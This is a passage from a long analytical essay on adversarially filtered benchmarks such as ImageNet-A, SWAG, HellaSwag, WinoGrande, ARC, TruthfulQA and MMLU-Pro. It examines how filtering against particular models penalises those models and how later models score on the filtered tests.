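Transfer was even stronger with real photographs. On the ImageNet photographs that all four surrogates got wrong, CLIP ViT-B/16 was right only 11.1 percent of the time, and LLaVA, at 41.4 percent, did worse than guessing. LLaVA presumably gave many of the same wrong answers as CLIP.

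### The table that nobody has published

No published study appears to have filtered one pool of photographs image by image against several models and then tested each model on the sets filtered against the others. Phang and colleagues did this kind of comparison with language models. The images in CounterAnimal and its ResNet-50 counterpart were selected using different models, but by whole background rather than one at a time. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard were filtered image by image, but from different starting pools.

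Such a study would produce a table with one row for each filter model and one column for each model tested. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures for ordinary ImageNet photographs are enough to fill in part of it, using simple failures in place of ImageNet-A's stricter rule:

| Photographs failed by | ResNet-50's score | Retrained ResNet-50's score | EfficientNet-B0's score | Zero-shot CLIP-L's score |
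|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| Retrained ResNet-50 | 18% | 0 | ? | ? |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 24% | ? | 0 | ? |
| Zero-shot CLIP-L | 46% | ? | ? | 0 |

The first row and first column are almost mirror images, and they have to be. The photographs that models A and B both fail are in both kept sets, so, with a and b again as their accuracies on the pool:

(1 − B's score on A's failures) × (1 − a) = (1 − A's score on B's failures) × (1 − b)

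If models A and B are equally accurate on the pool, A scores the same on B's failures as B does on A's. Swapping the filter model therefore shows how much their mistakes differ, but finding out which model is better, beyond what their pool accuracy already shows, requires a third model as the filter.

CLIP's missing score on EfficientNet-B0's failures would be especially useful because neither CLIP nor ResNet-50 was used to filter those photographs. ResNet-50 scores 24 percent on them. If CLIP again scored about 46 percent, its advantage would come from making different mistakes from ImageNet-trained networks in general, and replacing ResNet-50 with another such network would barely change it. Photographs filtered against a second web-trained model would then test the opposite case. If ResNet-50 beat CLIP on those, the advantage would belong to whichever kind of model was not used for filtering.

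To apply this to ImageNet-A, researchers would need its original pool, including the 81,413 dragonfly images, and the same ten-crop and confidence rules for every filter model. A stronger filter model will usually leave fewer images, so they would also need to keep equal numbers per class. The people choosing the final photographs should not know which model had failed on them. The table should also include each model's accuracy on the whole pool, to separate better recognition from different mistakes.

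## What happened to language benchmarks filtered against the models of their day?

Researchers were filtering language tests before ImageNet-A appeared, and much stronger models have since been tested on them. Two of the tests also have a comparison group, which ImageNet-A lacks. ARC kept the questions that its filter models answered correctly, and TruthfulQA includes questions that never went through its filter.

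The language tests also suggest another explanation for high scores. A later model may use shortcuts that the filter models were too weak to find. It would then be more capable than the filter models in some way, but not necessarily in the way the test's makers wanted to measure.

### SWAG lasted two months

Each question in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings. One question begins with a woman sitting down at a piano. In the right ending she sets her fingers on the keys, while a wrong one has her watching the dancers from the crowd. The right endings came from real captions, and a small language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption.

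They filtered the wrong endings instead of discarding whole questions. In each round, they split the questions at random and trained a classifier on 80 percent of them to tell real endings from generated ones. They then ran it on the other 20 percent and replaced the generated endings it easily identified with ones it misclassified. After many rounds, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the results and rejected gibberish.

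The filter model combined four simple classifiers based on the style of an ending: its length, how predictable its wording was, and which words it used. Zellers and his co-authors kept the model simple because they wanted to remove stylistic giveaways and leave questions that require knowledge of everyday physical events.

When the SWAG benchmark was released, the best model scored 59 percent and people scored 88. About two months later, BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, scored 86 percent.

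Three of SWAG's four authors then investigated how BERT had done it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with information missing:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Even without the caption and with the endings scrambled, BERT scored slightly higher than the previous best model had on intact questions. The generated endings evidently used words differently from the real ones, and BERT learned to recognise the difference.

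Some of BERT's 74.8 percent score without the caption may reflect common sense, since an ending such as "riding a horse using a hose" is implausible after any caption. This explanation is weaker for its score on scrambled words. BERT also made some use of the context, as its score was 12 points lower without the caption.

Besides the filter, the language model that generated SWAG's wrong endings was also weak. When Zellers and colleagues filtered again with the large version of BERT, using endings from that model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent because hardly any of the endings could mislead it. With endings from OpenAI's GPT, which produced much better text, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

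BERT did better on SWAG mainly because it was a much better text classifier, not because it made different mistakes from the filter models. Being a better classifier raised scores on SWAG more than it should have. A BERT trained on SWAG got only 34.6 percent on the harder test that SWAG's team built next.

### HellaSwag, where the filter model came first

HellaSwag used BERT-Large as the filter model and GPT to write the wrong endings. It kept some of SWAG's video captions and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Each round trained BERT afresh and replaced the wrong endings it could easily rule out. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. The finished set has 70,000 questions.

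| Model | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo (best at SWAG's release) | 59% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Base | – | 40.5% |
| GPT (wrote the wrong endings) | – | 41.7% |
| BERT-Large (filter model) | 86% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

BERT, the model used to filter HellaSwag, had the highest score of any model when the benchmark was released, whereas the model used to filter ImageNet-A comes last on it by construction. One reason is that HellaSwag's filtering selected endings, and BERT was trained afresh on tens of thousands of HellaSwag questions before it was tested, so it had no fixed set of errors to repeat.

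The crowd workers also undid some of the filtering. Before they replaced any endings, BERT scored 25.5 percent on the video-caption questions, about the same as guessing, but people scored only 60 percent. Replacing the endings that confused people made the questions easier for BERT too, and its score rose to 51.7 percent. Longer training may explain part of the increase.

The difficulty also carried over to other models. ESIM+ELMo, which was not used in the filtering, scored 26 points lower on HellaSwag than on SWAG. BERT-Base, a smaller version of the filter model, scored about the same as GPT, which is the same size. This shows no clear penalty for being related to the filter model, though the comparison is imperfect because GPT was used to write the endings.

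Zellers and colleagues also tried to predict how hard HellaSwag would be for future models by filtering the WikiHow questions with weaker models and testing BERT-Large on the results. BERT-Large scored 63 percent when BERT-Base was the filter model, compared with roughly 40 percent when BERT-Large was itself the filter model. Part of the difference comes from BERT-Large not being the filter model and part from its being three times the size of BERT-Base, but the experiment can't separate the two.

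Zellers and colleagues also extrapolated from the computing power used to train existing models. They estimated that, without better algorithms, reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. Large language models have since reached that level with vastly more hardware and better methods. It is unclear from their high scores whether they reason about the events or have learned to detect machine-written text, as earlier models did with SWAG. Zellers and colleagues had foreseen the second possibility and proposed using those models to filter a new test.

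### WinoGrande and the missing twins

WinoGrande's questions are based on the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the other replaces "large" with "small." The reader has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing that one word reverses the answer, so someone who always picks the trophy gets exactly one of the two right.

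Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers trained the filter model, RoBERTa (a better-trained variant of BERT), on 6,000 of these questions. They discarded those 6,000 and used the model to produce features for the other 47,000. They then ran AFLite, which trained 64 simple classifiers per round on 10,000 questions each and deleted up to 500 questions at a time with a predictability score of at least 0.75. About a quarter of the questions survived.

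Many of the deleted questions could be answered from their tone. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting, and the model must choose what "them" refers to. The positive word goes with the object the monkey likes, so a model can match the two without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Counting individual words would not expose this pattern, because "exciting" alone does not indicate the answer.

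*WinoGrande* reports accuracy at release of 79.1 percent for RoBERTa, 64.9 for BERT and 94.0 for people. Random guessing would score 50. RoBERTa was again the best model on a test that its own features had helped to filter. A fully trained RoBERTa can do more than the simple classifiers that AFLite uses for filtering.

RoBERTa's score depended heavily on the deleted questions. It performed no better than chance on the test after training on the 9,248 training questions that survived the filter, but scored 74.7 percent after training on 10,234 questions from the whole collection, most of which AFLite had deleted. RoBERTa must have learned something from the deleted questions that helped it answer the surviving ones. Perhaps the deleted questions contained some real common sense along with the giveaways. Or the surviving questions may still contain fainter versions of the same giveaways, which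 a model can use once it has learned them from clearer examples.

UNICORN later scored 91.2 percent on WinoGrande, close to the human score, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says this happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The paper also argues that many of the questions left after filtering are not proper Winograd schemas. AFLite could delete one sentence of a pair and leave the other, and a question without its twin no longer penalises a model for relying on simple associations. WinoGrande's creators estimate that about a third of the remaining questions lack a twin, while their critics put the share at slightly more than half.

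Later models mostly answered without training on WinoGrande's questions, so their scores are not directly comparable with RoBERTa's or UNICORN's. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 percent for GPT-4, which was given a few examples in its prompt, 83.7 for Google's Gemma 2 27B, and 69.2 and 80.2 for the smallest and largest models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. The answers to the official test are secret, so researchers usually use 1,267 validation questions whose answers are public and may have been in a model's training data.

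The two LLaMA 2 models come from the same developer and are presumably about equally unlike RoBERTa, so the 11-point gap between them is hard to attribute to the choice of filter model. The larger model is better at these questions, but as with BERT on SWAG, the extra skill may not be common sense.

### ARC kept the easy questions

ARC consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for students aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, divided the questions using two simple programs. The retrieval solver combines the question with each possible answer, searches 280 gigabytes of web text for a similar sentence, and picks the answer with the best match. The word-association solver picks the answer whose words appear near the question's words most often relative to chance.

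A question went into the Challenge Set if both solvers got it wrong, and into the Easy Set otherwise. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is easy because the web has many sentences about barometers and pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is a Challenge question. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears more often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

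| Solver | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original web text (filter model) | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| Word association (filter model) | 2.0% | 77.8% |
| Retrieval, different text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| DGEM, a neural network | 27.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDAF, a neural network | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

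The two solvers used to filter the Challenge Set score slightly above zero on it because they received partial credit for ties that included the right answer. Clark and colleagues mark both scores as affected by the filtering.

In the third row, the Challenge Set score rose because the program no longer matched the one used as the filter, not because it had become better at science questions. When the same retrieval program searched a different collection of text, its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1 to 20 percent, but its score on the Easy Set fell by 12 points. Its accuracy over both sets together fell slightly, from about 50 to about 49 percent.

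Even so, 20 percent is below what guessing would give. Clark and colleagues suspect that both text collections led the program to some of the same wrong answers. Changing the text made its answers more like random guesses, which are right a quarter of the time on four-way questions.

Results on the Easy Set also show roughly how much the two filter models' errors overlapped. The retrieval solver missed about a quarter of the Easy questions. The word-association solver must have answered nearly all of those correctly, because questions that both solvers missed went into the Challenge Set. Given the sizes of the two sets, the word-association solver would score about 34 percent on all the questions the retrieval solver missed, compared with about 53 percent on all the questions. The two solvers thus shared many failures even though they work differently, probably because both relied on the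 same web text.

At release, none of the other systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Most of them began by retrieving sentences in much the same way as the filter model, so they failed on the same kinds of questions. TableILP did not use this kind of retrieval, and it had the smallest gap between its Easy Set and Challenge Set scores, at 9 points compared with 32 for DGEM. But TableILP contained little science knowledge and scored low on the Easy Set too, so its score had less room to drop.

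*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a much harder test, reports that leading language models scored over 90 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Such models should have little trouble with school science questions from either the Challenge or the Easy set. A small gap between their scores on the two sets would not prove that they had overcome any special difficulty in the Challenge questions, because two scores close to 100 percent are necessarily close to each other. The gap is more informative for models with mid-range scores.

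### TruthfulQA and the effect of one prompt

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote all 817 questions themselves. They tested the first batch on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and sampled several answers to each question. They dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on GPT-3.

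This second group is a less neutral comparison than ARC's Easy Set. Lin and her co-authors wrote it after learning what kind of question GPT-3 got wrong, and they used that experience, so GPT-3's errors influenced the unfiltered questions too.

The table gives average truth scores for answers that people judged from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Lin and colleagues published scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the filtered scores can be calculated from those.

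| Model and prompt | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt used in filtering | 14.4 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, no prompt | 24.0 | 31.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, chat prompt | 44.4 | 49.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 57.8 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 21.7 | 25.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 23.8 | 28.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 28.9 | 29.8 | 0.9 |
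| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 39.6 | 37.5 | −2.1 |

The model used for filtering has a gap of 14 points, while the 13 other models tested average about 2.5 points. Most of the extra difficulty of the filtered questions is therefore specific to that model.

The gap also depends on the prompt. The filtering prompt contains a few ordinary trivia questions with their answers, and GPT-3's gap is about half as large without it. The "helpful" prompt, which tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, nearly removes the gap. This is partly because "I have no comment" counts as true, and a model can give that answer to any question, filtered or not. But the gap also narrows with the chat prompt or with no prompt. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the CLIP model used to choose CounterAnimal's backgrounds did better when they varied its prompt.

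At release, the best-scoring model gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions when given the helpful prompt, compared with 94 percent for a person. Only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative.

#### Were the largest models really less truthful?

TruthfulQA became known for the surprising finding that larger models did worse. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37 percent of the questions and the largest to 20 percent. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models imitating their training text, including its myths, more faithfully. But they had filtered the questions against the largest GPT-3, and that filtering could have produced the same pattern.

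The researchers had several reasons to think filtering was not the main cause of larger models' lower truthfulness. In another developer's GPT-Neo/J family, truthfulness fell from 44 percent for the smallest model to 27 percent for the largest, although none of those models had been used to filter the questions. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia ("What can mops be used for?" instead of "What can broomsticks be used for?"), larger models did better. Rewording the questions while keeping their meaning made little difference to the scores.

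From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the average truth score falls by about 9 points on the unfiltered questions and about 14 on the filtered ones. Filtering seems to have exaggerated the decline but not created it.

#### Did the gap close?

The accuracy gap between filtered and unfiltered questions did not clearly close for the next generation of models. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports results separately for the two groups, with models choosing among written answers instead of composing their own. When each LLaMA 2 model picked the answer it rated most probable, the 7-billion-parameter version was correct on 31 percent of the filtered questions and 38 percent of the unfiltered ones. The corresponding figures were 43 and 44 percent for the 13-billion version, and 33 and 43 percent for the 70-billion version.

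With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a gap of three or four points. The 10-point gap for the largest model is harder to attribute to chance. But the same study also tested a rule that picks the answer whose probability rises most when the model is given the question. Under this rule, the three gaps became 5, 0 and −3 points, and accuracy rose above 55 percent on both groups. As with GPT-3's prompts, the method of getting an answer from the model affected accuracy more than whether the question had passed the filter.

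Scores have risen a great deal since then. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to human level on a new two-choice version. It also reports that larger models now tend to do better, even before the extra training that turns them into chatbots. At that level, any remaining gap between filtered and unfiltered questions has to be small. A model that answers 95 percent of the 817 questions correctly misses 41, and even if all 41 were filtered questions, the gap would be about nine points.

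Most of the improvement probably came from training models to be truthful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better after it. Any advantage GPT-4 had from being a different model from GPT-3 would have been the same before and after that training, so it can't explain the jump. But OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, and the benchmark's creators note that developers may have targeted it or questions inspired by it.

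#### How much is contamination?

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, measured how much models benefit from TruthfulQA being public. They wrote new questions by hand to match the published ones on misconceptions. To check the match, they showed people two published questions and one new one. People picked out the new one 31 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Models older than TruthfulQA also did about equally well on both sets, but newer models did better on the published questions. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher on those, GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher, and the largest difference among 20 models was 16 points.

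This is fairly strong evidence that the published questions, or something very like them, had influenced the models' training. The effect is also large compared with most of the gaps between filtered and unfiltered questions. A model that has learned the answers will do well on both groups, which would shrink the gap even if the model were no more truthful.

Haimes and colleagues made new questions to match only the unfiltered ones, because making new filtered questions would have required the version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues used, which is no longer available. A test filtered against a commercial model can thus become impossible to extend once the company withdraws that model. Haimes and colleagues also found that two later models from the GPT-3 family, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, still did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones.

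The creators also had to address a flaw in the original multiple-choice format. *Gaming TruthfulQA* describes a simple decision tree that chooses the right answer 79.6 percent of the time without access to the question. Several wrong answers are often rewordings of one another, so the odd one out tends to be right. This resembles BERT's success with SWAG's endings, but the creators found little sign that models exploit it. A model that relied on spotting the odd one out should do worse with only two options, but nearly all models did better than with the original longer list. This is only weak evidence, because guessing is also easier with two options.

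### Humanity's Last Exam, filtered against frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam dates from a time when language models were getting close to full marks on ordinary exams. Subject experts around the world wrote its 2,500 questions, which range from mathematics to the humanities. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the organisers automatically tested each question on leading language models of the time, and experts then reviewed those that were hard enough.

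Early scores were very low. *ReThinker* (2026) reports scores below 10 percent for GPT-4 and Claude 3 on the text-only questions, and about 25 percent for xAI's Grok-4. By early 2026 the best model on the public leaderboard had scored about 38 percent, according to *Watson & Holmes*.

Scores of a few percent are weak evidence of ability. About 24 percent of the text-only questions are multiple-choice, and if those had five options each, random guessing would earn about 5 percent of the total marks. A filter model that failed a question once by bad luck could also get it right on a second try. Scores of 25 or 38 percent are far too high to come from guessing, because most of the questions require a short exact answer.

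It is harder to tell whether a model that scores 38 percent is more capable than the filter models or just fails on different questions. The published set contains no questions that the filter models answered correctly, so it has no equivalent of ARC's Easy Set. Knowing the share of candidate questions that the filter removed because a model got them right would help a lot.

Suppose the filter models together answered 20 percent of the candidate questions correctly, and the filter removed those questions. The new model answers 38 percent of the remaining 80 percent, which is about 30 percent of all the candidates. Even if it failed every removed question, it would still have answered more of the candidates than all the filter models combined, so its lead could not come only from making different mistakes.

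More generally, write a for the share that the filter removed and s for the new model's score on what was left. The new model must be more accurate on the whole pool than any filter model if:

s × (1 − a) > a, or equivalently a < s ÷ (1 + s)

If the new model scores 38 percent, it is certainly better on the original pool as long as the filter removed less than about 28 percent of the questions. If the filter removed more, the score alone isn't enough to tell which model is better, and someone would have to test the new model on the removed questions.

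The limit on the share removed cannot exceed 50 percent, even for a perfect score. ImageNet-A's filter removed 89 percent of the dragonfly photographs, so by this argument no score on the rest could prove that a later model was better on the whole pool. Later scores are much easier to interpret when a filter removes only a few questions. Such a filter works best when the question writers already know what the models find hard, but then the models have influenced the questions before filtering begins.

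## How large is the penalty on the filter model, and does using many models remove it?

A filter model scores zero on a test made up of questions it got wrong, whatever its ability. The filter penalty is more informative. It is the score a model loses on a kept set because that model, or a closely related one, was used in the filtering. Measuring it requires the same model's scores on two kept sets from one pool, one filtered using the model and one filtered without it.

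### Eighteen filter models and eighteen test-takers

Phang and colleagues made this comparison with 18 language models and four datasets. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and others of that generation, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33 percent. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests about everyday situations.

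Phang and colleagues trained two versions of each pretrained model on different amounts of data, so the versions' final weights differed. They trained the first on a small part of the training data (10 percent for MNLI and SNLI) and used its features in AFLite, which deletes questions that are easy for simple classifiers. They trained the second on nearly all of the data and tested it on the filtered sets. They also changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training questions, not from the test questions they were filtering.

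Most filter models removed more than half of the test questions in the first round. Stronger filter models generally left harder tests. Most of the 18 models got 80 to 90 percent of the full MNLI test right, but none scored above 45 percent on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

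The weakest models were a mild exception, scoring slightly higher on three of the datasets as the filter model got stronger. This may be because weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model would then keep the questions on which those rules fail, and other weak models would score below chance on them. A strong filter model would answer those questions correctly and so remove them. If so, a filter can penalise models that share the filter model's weaknesses even if they don't share its pretraining.

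The ranking of the models changed with the filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did well on the full test still tended to do well on the filtered ones, though not always in the same order. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with a strong model scrambled the ranking, even among models that had no connection to the filter.

No model rose in the ranking when the test set was filtered with its own pretrained base. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

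A change of several places in rank may reflect only a small difference in score. On SNLI, the five best models scored between 92.6 and 93.1 percent before any filtering, so a fraction of a point could move a model from first to fifth. Phang and colleagues also suggest that chance could explain the unstable rankings. After strong filtering, all models scored between 35 and 45 percent on MNLI and SNLI, which is close to guessing, so a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. Chance could well account for the reshuffling among models unconnected to the filter. It doesn't explain the results as well for models tested on data filtered with their own base model, because some of the middle-ranked ones should have risen by luck, and none did.

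Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question. They agreed strongly about the questions that AFLite deleted in its first round, but less about the kept questions, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the questions it kept. Some of the reshuffling may therefore depend on questions without a clear right answer.

Phang and colleagues ran a smaller check on tests that people wrote to fool a particular model. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), the writers targeted BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the 18 models scored at chance on the first round, and almost all did on the later rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance (one third) on those rounds, which suggests that the writers had found its particular mistakes.

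AdversarialQA, in which models find answers in a passage, has three sets of questions, each written against a different model. Sets written against stronger models were again harder for all models, with signs of an extra drop in the target model's score. Only two of the 18 models were targets in either test, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the size of the penalty.

### A filter aimed at one shortcut

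A filter can remove only some of the questions that the filter model gets right. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges and tried to remove only those that a model can answer without reading the question. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only the four options. Haiku scored 38.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

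One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't how the law is worded. A model that knows the civil code can reject that option without seeing the question.

Haiku saw each set of options eight times in random orders, and Ovcharov dropped the question if Haiku picked the right option at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7 percent of questions. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with about 0.2 expected from guessing. The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 68 percent.

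On the kept questions, with the question still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, scored 51.5.

A preference for particular letters can distort such scores, since option A is right on 29 percent of the kept questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92 percent of the time and scored 29.2 percent, more than most of the other models. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's mix of letters would earn if its choices had nothing to do with the content:

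score from habit = sum over A, B, C and D of (how often the model picks the letter × how often the letter is right)

For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 28.7 percent, half a point below its actual score. GPT-5.6 chose the letters evenly, which would earn 25.0 percent, and it scored 26.5 points above that. Of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering, three others scored well above what their letter habits would earn: Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0 points, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The remaining 14 did so by 3.1 points or less. Haiku scored 4.3 points below what its habit would earn, because the filter had favoured questions on which Haiku's preferred option is wrong.

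Most of GPT-5.6's lead over Haiku existed before the filtering. On a sample of the removed questions, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9 percent without seeing the question, and Haiku scored 80.0 percent. If the removed and kept questions were recombined in their original proportions, GPT-5.6 would score about 60 percent on the whole bank and Haiku about 40 percent. Filtering therefore widened the lead from roughly 21 points to 31. About two-thirds of GPT-5.6's lead on the kept set reflects a greater ability to exploit the options, and about a third reflects Haiku's role as the filter model.

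The filter did protect against models that answer like Haiku. Of the 18 models, Ovcharov tested 12 first, and ten of those picked the same option as Haiku on 42 to 53 percent of the kept questions, compared with the 25 percent expected if the choices were unrelated. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku on only 35 percent. Coming from the same company as Haiku made little difference, since Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it less often than nine of the other models.

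Because this filter targets a shortcut, the kept questions are still a usable test for Haiku, the filter model. In a sample of 400 kept and 200 removed questions, Haiku scored 57.5 percent on the kept ones and 80.5 percent on the removed ones with the question visible, a difference of 23 points. GPT-5.6 scored 96 percent on both groups, and the other 11 models scored an average of 20 points lower on the kept questions. Haiku's extra three points could easily be chance in a sample this small, so its penalty, which was plain when the question was hidden, is hard to detect on the exam as people normally take it.

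The exam questions had been public since July 2024, so the strongest models might have remembered them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the wording in 8.6 percent of cases, which suggests some exposure, but it was no better at picking the right option blind on those questions. This is decent evidence against memorisation. A better check would be to test an equally strong model trained before the questions appeared, but Ovcharov could not find one.

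The result comes from one exam and one filter model, so it shows that a filter can fail against a stronger model but not how often this happens.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Test builders can filter items by how many models in a group fail them, rather than by whether a single model does. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks, is an example. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), each task needs more than two software libraries, has a longer solution than average, and was too hard for more than half of the models tested.

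A panel member can score well above zero on the kept set, because an item it solves stays in the set if enough other members fail it. But Li (2026) proved in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a member's own vote can never raise its score.

The proof compares two panels that differ in only one model. One includes model A, and the other includes an outside model U instead. The remaining models give the same answers in both cases, so the choice between A and U matters only for items that one correct answer beyond theirs would remove.

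Even on those items, which of A and U is on the panel matters only if one answers correctly and the other doesn't. The filter then keeps the item if the one on the panel got it wrong, and removes it otherwise.

Replacing A's vote with U's therefore removes only items that A got wrong and adds only items that A got right, so A's accuracy on the kept set stays the same or rises.

For example, suppose A's panel keeps 100 items and A got 40 of them right. If U replaces A on the panel, five items that A got wrong leave the set and three that A got right enter it. A now has 43 right out of 98, or 43.9 percent, so its own vote had lowered its score by 3.9 points. A test filtered by a single model is the extreme case because there are no other voters. Every item is at the threshold, and the filter model's score falls to zero.

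The proof applies only to the answers that A gave when it voted. If A answers again, its answers may differ, so the direction of the effect is no longer certain. The proof also doesn't show that A falls behind other models. Items that A gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too, so A's vote may also lower their scores.

### How the penalty changes with the size of the panel

To separate the effect of a model's own vote from a general change in difficulty, Li compared model A's scores on two test sets. For one set, an outside model replaced A on the panel; for the other, it replaced a different member. The penalty is the difference between A's two scores. Li measured it with stored answers from many language models, using random panels and rules like those of the published benchmarks. Li kept a BigCodeBench task if fewer than half of the panel solved it, and an MMLU question if no more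 than half answered it correctly.

| Models on the panel | Penalty on BigCodeBench (points) | Penalty on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 to 9 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 4.07 | 6.48 |
| 32 | about 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 64 | about 0.55 | 1.03 |
| 96 | 0.39 | – |

On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty, as expected if tasks range evenly from very easy to very hard. On a panel of eight, the number of other members that solve a given task would then be equally likely to be anything from zero to seven, so it would be exactly at the threshold about one time in eight. On a panel of 96, it would be there about one time in 96. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly at first and began to halve with each doubling only at around 32 models.

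A panel member also loses points when its relatives, meaning other models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, vote. Larger random panels contain more of these relatives, and the part of the penalty due to them did not shrink as panels grew, although the part due to the member's own vote did. The relatives' part stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU.

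### Penalties on answers and models that never voted

BigCodeBench poses each task both as a long technical description and as a short request. Li used the answers of panels of eight models to the long version as votes, then scored the same models on the short version. The panel members still lost 1.24 points on the short version, compared with 4.05 on the long one. With other panel sizes, and with the two versions swapped, the penalty on the new answers was 31 to 34 percent of the penalty on the answers used as votes.

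So about a third of the penalty comes from a lasting weakness in the model, such as trouble with a certain software library. The rest depends on the particular answers it gave, including any bad luck in them. GPT-3's extra difficulty with TruthfulQA's filtered questions likewise shrank when researchers dropped the filtering prompt. Because the two versions of BigCodeBench share the same tasks, a model's penalty might be even smaller on different tasks.

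Li next looked at models that had never voted but had relatives on the panel. For each of seven lines, Li compared two panels of eight models. The first had four members from the line, and the second kept one of them and replaced the other three with similarly capable models from outside the line. The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the first panel's set, relative to unrelated models of similar ability. The loss was detectable in every line except Mistral, and ranged from 0.33 to 1.0 points in those six.

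This effect is small, much smaller than the several points a voting member loses on a panel of that size, but it could still decide which of two closely matched models scores higher. Phang and colleagues filtered with a single model and tested another version of it. That is a much closer relationship, which is probably part of why they saw larger effects.

Li picked panels at random, but benchmark builders choose theirs, often from whatever models are cheap to run. Li also inferred each model's line from its name, which doesn't always show what the model was derived from.

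### MMLU-Pro, where Llama 2 had half of the votes

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. To build it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small open models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. The models were far from varied, since four were versions of Meta's Llama 2, two were versions of Yi, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The team then added questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and asked experts to remove faulty questions.

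The votes aren't public, so Li could not rerun the filter. Li looked for MMLU's 14,042 questions in the finished test and found 6,580 with the same wording. If the filter started from the same 14,042, it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the missing questions. The review or changes in wording account for the rest, and the release doesn't show why any given question is missing.

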